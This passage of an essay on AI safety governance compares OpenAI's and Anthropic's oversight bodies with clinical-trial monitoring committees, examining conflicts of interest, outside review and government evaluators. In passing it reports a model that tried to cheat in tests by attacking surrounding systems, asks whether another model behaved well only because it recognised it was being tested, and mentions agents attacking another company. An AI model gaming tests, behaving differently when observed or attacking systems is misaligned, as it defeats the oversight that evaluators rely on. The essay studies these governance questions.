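Little is publicly known about what SSC members earn or own. The terms that Not For Private Gain lists don't limit their pay or forbid them to hold OpenAI shares. The terms do require conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI hasn't published the details. The campaign also points out that two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Neither is known to sit on the SSC, but someone who runs a customer company can depend on OpenAI without owning shares in it.

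Even a member with no personal stake helps to run the Foundation, which held shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. Under the invented figures in the earlier illustration, releasing the model would be worth $3 billion to the Foundation.

No committee member would personally receive that money, which the Foundation could spend on medical research or other good causes. The conflict is therefore less blatant, and perhaps easier to overlook. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, a duty to ignore shareholders' interests should cover its interests too. But its directors also owe a duty to the Foundation, and they could reasonably think that a richer charity does more for humanity.

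The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares only if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the $500 billion valuation at the restructuring, a tenfold rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Like the new recruit's options, the warrant rewards rapid growth, and an accident can't push its value below zero. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it could bias the SSC towards speed.

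By the standard for US officials, every member of the SSC has a financial conflict of interest, because each helps to direct an organisation that has one. The committee is still a useful check on management, but it resembles a drug company's board more than a trial's monitoring committee.

### Anthropic's trustees

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are better separated from the company's shares. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they own none, and that Anthropic's filing for its public offering bars them from holding its stock directly. A trustee might still own a little through a pension or an index fund. If a trustee had $1 million in a fund that held 2% of its assets in Anthropic, a 2% fall in the share price would cost the trustee $400, which seems too little to worry about.

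In April this year, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, and promised them regular briefings. The trustees can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. An outside review becomes compulsory if they do so and a second condition is also met.

However, the trustees can't refuse permission for an ordinary release. If they found an approved report unconvincing, they could ask for an outside review, press the directors to intervene or eventually elect different directors. The model might have millions of users before any of these steps had an effect.

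The trustees can block a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what its rivals are doing. Requiring the trustees' approval for any model that crosses one of the company's most serious thresholds would be a modest change, and it would give the people with the least financial interest in the decision a vote on those models.

### Anthropic's external reviewers

Anthropic's strictest conflict-of-interest rule applies to its external reviewers, who have no vote. The table compares them with a trial committee's members and with the two people who approve Anthropic's releases. The last column covers only what the *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires, and other company rules may apply.

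| Tie | Trial committee member, FDA 2024 draft | Anthropic's external reviewer | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company under review | Should have none | Must have none | No limit |
| Such shares held by the person's boss | No specific rule | Forbidden | No limit |
| Shares in a direct competitor | Should have none | No specific rule | No limit |
| Part in the project under review | Should have none | No specific rule | No limit |
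| Strong prior views | Usually a reason to choose someone else | No specific rule | No limit |

The rule on external reviewers' shareholdings is stricter than the FDA's and closely resembles the one for auditors. It may be too strict now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The policy doesn't define a "financial interest", so a literal reading could exclude a university whose endowment holds a few Anthropic shares, or a researcher whose head of department owns an index fund. Anthropic could avoid this by exempting diversified funds, as the US government does for its officials.

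Under Anthropic's rule, a researcher whose boss owned one share couldn't comment on a Risk Report that Dario Amodei, who has a stake of about $19.7 billion, had already approved. Anthropic could fairly reply that readers need at least one opinion from somebody without a stake. But then the rule does more to make the commentary credible than to keep financial interests out of the decision.

Anthropic's outside reviewers get good access. The company will remove material from their copy of the report only for legal reasons, and it expects to spend time answering their questions. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Anthropic asks them to judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the public version leaves out anything important to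 their disagreements.

Since July, different reviewers have been able to review different sections, as long as every section is covered. This makes it easier to find specialists, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees how the sections fit together. For example, a biologist might accept the biological safeguards because they assume the model's weights are secure, while a security expert doubts this but never sees the biology section.

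A heavily redacted report needs a review only if the trust asks for one or the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. Anthropic's own staff decide whether a model has crossed it, and an outside opinion would help with that decision.

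In its record of changes to the policy, which runs to July 2026, Anthropic doesn't attribute any change to a formal external review. Informal criticism has had some effect. Anthropic clarified the automation threshold in April after readers of version 3.0 found it ambiguous. The closest precedent for a full review is from 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR broadly agreed with the company that the risk was very low, so this case doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a review that disagreed with it.

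### Ways an outsider can lose independence

An outside reviewer who owns no shares may still want to be hired again. Suppose an organisation earns $200,000 for reviewing a model and expects ten more contracts of the same size over five years. If a harsh review raised the chance of losing those contracts by ten percentage points, it would cost the organisation $200,000 on average, as much as the fee for the review. Anthropic's rule against teams that depend entirely on AI developers would still allow a team that gets half its income from them.

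The developer could reduce the problem further by appointing reviewers for a fixed term and agreeing all the fees in advance. It could also ban them from doing other paid work for the company for, say, two years after their term ends. In the VIGOR trial, such a ban would have stopped the chair from signing his consulting contract with Merck. Some good candidates would refuse these terms, particularly academics whose students hope to work at a frontier developer.

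Shares in rival developers raise the same problems as shares in competitors do in clinical trials. Former employees need particular care, because they often understand the technology best but may still own shares in the company they left. Asking candidates about their financial interests in every major developer and in suppliers such as chip makers would reveal most of these conflicts.

Strong opinions are harder to screen for. The OpenAI Foundation presents Christiano's willingness to take catastrophic risk seriously as a reason for appointing him. Under a strict reading of the FDA's advice on prior views, it might count against him. That reading seems wrong here, because almost everyone qualified to judge a frontier model has thought hard about whether such models are dangerous, whereas a trial committee judges one treatment and can usually find a cardiologist with no firm opinion of it.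 A developer would do better to choose members who disagree with each other, and to avoid those who couldn't describe any evidence that would change their minds.

### The Women's Health Initiative

A sponsor can put pressure on the outside members of a review body even when nobody owns shares in it. The US National Institutes of Health, a government agency with no stock, pressed the monitoring board of two hormone therapy trials it sponsored. The trials were part of the Women's Health Initiative, which began in the 1990s, and included more than 27,000 postmenopausal women.

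The trial of oestrogen combined with progestin stopped in 2002 after the board concluded that the treatment was doing more harm than good. The board's members later disagreed about whether to stop the other trial, of oestrogen alone, and the agency ended it in early 2004. That may have been the right decision, but a public agency has to protect its reputation and answer to politicians and patients, which can push it towards caution as easily as shares can push a company towards release.

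An AI developer's review body might not be independent even if its members and their sponsor had no financial stake. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could sell all its shares and still want the Safety and Security Committee to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

Ellenberg considers ways for someone outside the sponsor to vet a monitoring committee's members, but has doubts about these methods. If a regulator had to approve each member, appointments would take longer, and the regulator might find it awkward to reject the advice of people it had chosen. A professional society could keep a list of approved experts, but many of its own leaders might have ties to the industry. Whoever does the vetting also has to know the field well enough to recognise a conflict of interest that a candidate hasn't disclosed.

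Anthropic's trustees must already approve its external reviewers, but the company still draws up the list. It would be better for the trustees to find candidates themselves and let the company object, with written reasons, to any it considered unsuitable. Because the Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, that company would need a different arrangement. It could ask a university or a scientific academy to nominate people.

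### Expertise, secrecy and speed

OpenAI's tests of Astra show why outsiders need technical knowledge. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included those problems, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. In another test, the company gave models opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A good reviewer would ask whether Astra didn't cheat only because it recognised that it was being tested.

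A retired general or a corporate lawyer might not think of that question, but either may be better than an engineer at noticing that management has dodged one. A committee therefore doesn't need seven machine learning researchers, though it probably needs at least two, in case one is ill or has to step aside. Anthropic wants external reviewers who understand how safety tests can mislead.

Developers often cite secrecy as a reason to keep reviews internal, and a full safety report could help a rival copy a model or a criminal get around its safeguards. But Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so five outsiders who read the report on the company's premises and sign the same confidentiality terms would add little to the risk of a leak.

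A more serious objection is that outside review could delay a release. If outsiders had started a 30-day review on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, they would have delayed the launch by four weeks. But they could have started in early August, when OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, and finished at about the time the company released the model. Outside review needn't take much longer than internal review if both begin together.

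Outsiders can also work quickly when a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. But waiting even a day or two for a committee would be too long while agents were attacking another company, so employees have to be able to stop a model immediately, without asking anyone.

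Delay can also harm people outside the company. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which OpenAI began reporting to its maintainers. Security teams might find more flaws sooner if they had earlier access to such a model. Outside reviewers who own no shares have little to gain from an early release and would share the blame for a disaster, so they could be too cautious. They should have to explain what further evidence would change their minds and how soon the company could produce it.

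### Letting insiders inform and outsiders vote

A mixed body is meant to use employees' knowledge without giving them control of the result, which depends heavily on who votes. Suppose four outsiders and three employees vote, and the employees always favour release. They then need the support of only one outsider. If each outsider independently had a 30% chance of favouring release, a majority would approve it 76% of the time. If only the outsiders voted, and release needed three of their four votes, the chance of approval would fall to 8%.

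Real members look at the same evidence, so their votes would be correlated and the gap would be smaller. The example still shows that a majority of outsiders isn't enough to make a body independent if the employees vote as a group.

As in clinical trials, employees would present the evidence in an open session and leave before the outsiders discussed it. This would let the outsiders speak more freely than the VIGOR board could with a Merck employee in the room. The outsiders should also be able to speak to any engineer without a manager present, because an engineer who doubts a model may be willing to tell them things that he or she wouldn't say in front of a boss.

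Even with outsiders on the committee, employees would still choose what to present. If the committee saw only the company's tests, it couldn't know about tests the company hadn't run. The outsiders therefore need their own technical staff, who could repeat a few important tests and look through incident records. Those staff shouldn't receive company shares either, or the people briefing the committee would have the same conflict of interest as the employees.

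Pausing a model should also be easier than restarting it. Any senior safety employee could pause a model, but resuming after a serious incident would need the outsiders' approval. At OpenAI, people outside the project would then have decided whether to restart testing on 7 July. They might have approved it too, since the company's own experts hadn't understood what the agents were doing. But they would have had to ask why the server had crashed before anyone turned the agents back on.

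A developer's board would probably want the power to overrule the outsiders, and company law may require it to keep that power. The board could promise to publish its reasons whenever it overruled them, which would make doing so at least as awkward as it is for a clinical trial's sponsor to overrule its monitoring committee.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The outsiders could also come from the government. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law by 4 December.

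Government evaluators would solve some of the problems above. The developer wouldn't choose or pay them, and the federal law on financial conflicts of interest would already cover them. They could also watch a model during training, which a committee that meets only before each release can't do. They might still hope for a job at the company, where the pay is far higher, so the law would need to restrict such moves for a time.

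The government has interests of its own, as the Women's Health Initiative showed. It may want a powerful model for its armed forces, or fear that a delay will help China. It could also become a shareholder. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake. An evaluator who owned no shares would then work for an employer with billions of dollars that depend on the developers' success, much as the members of the SSC do now.
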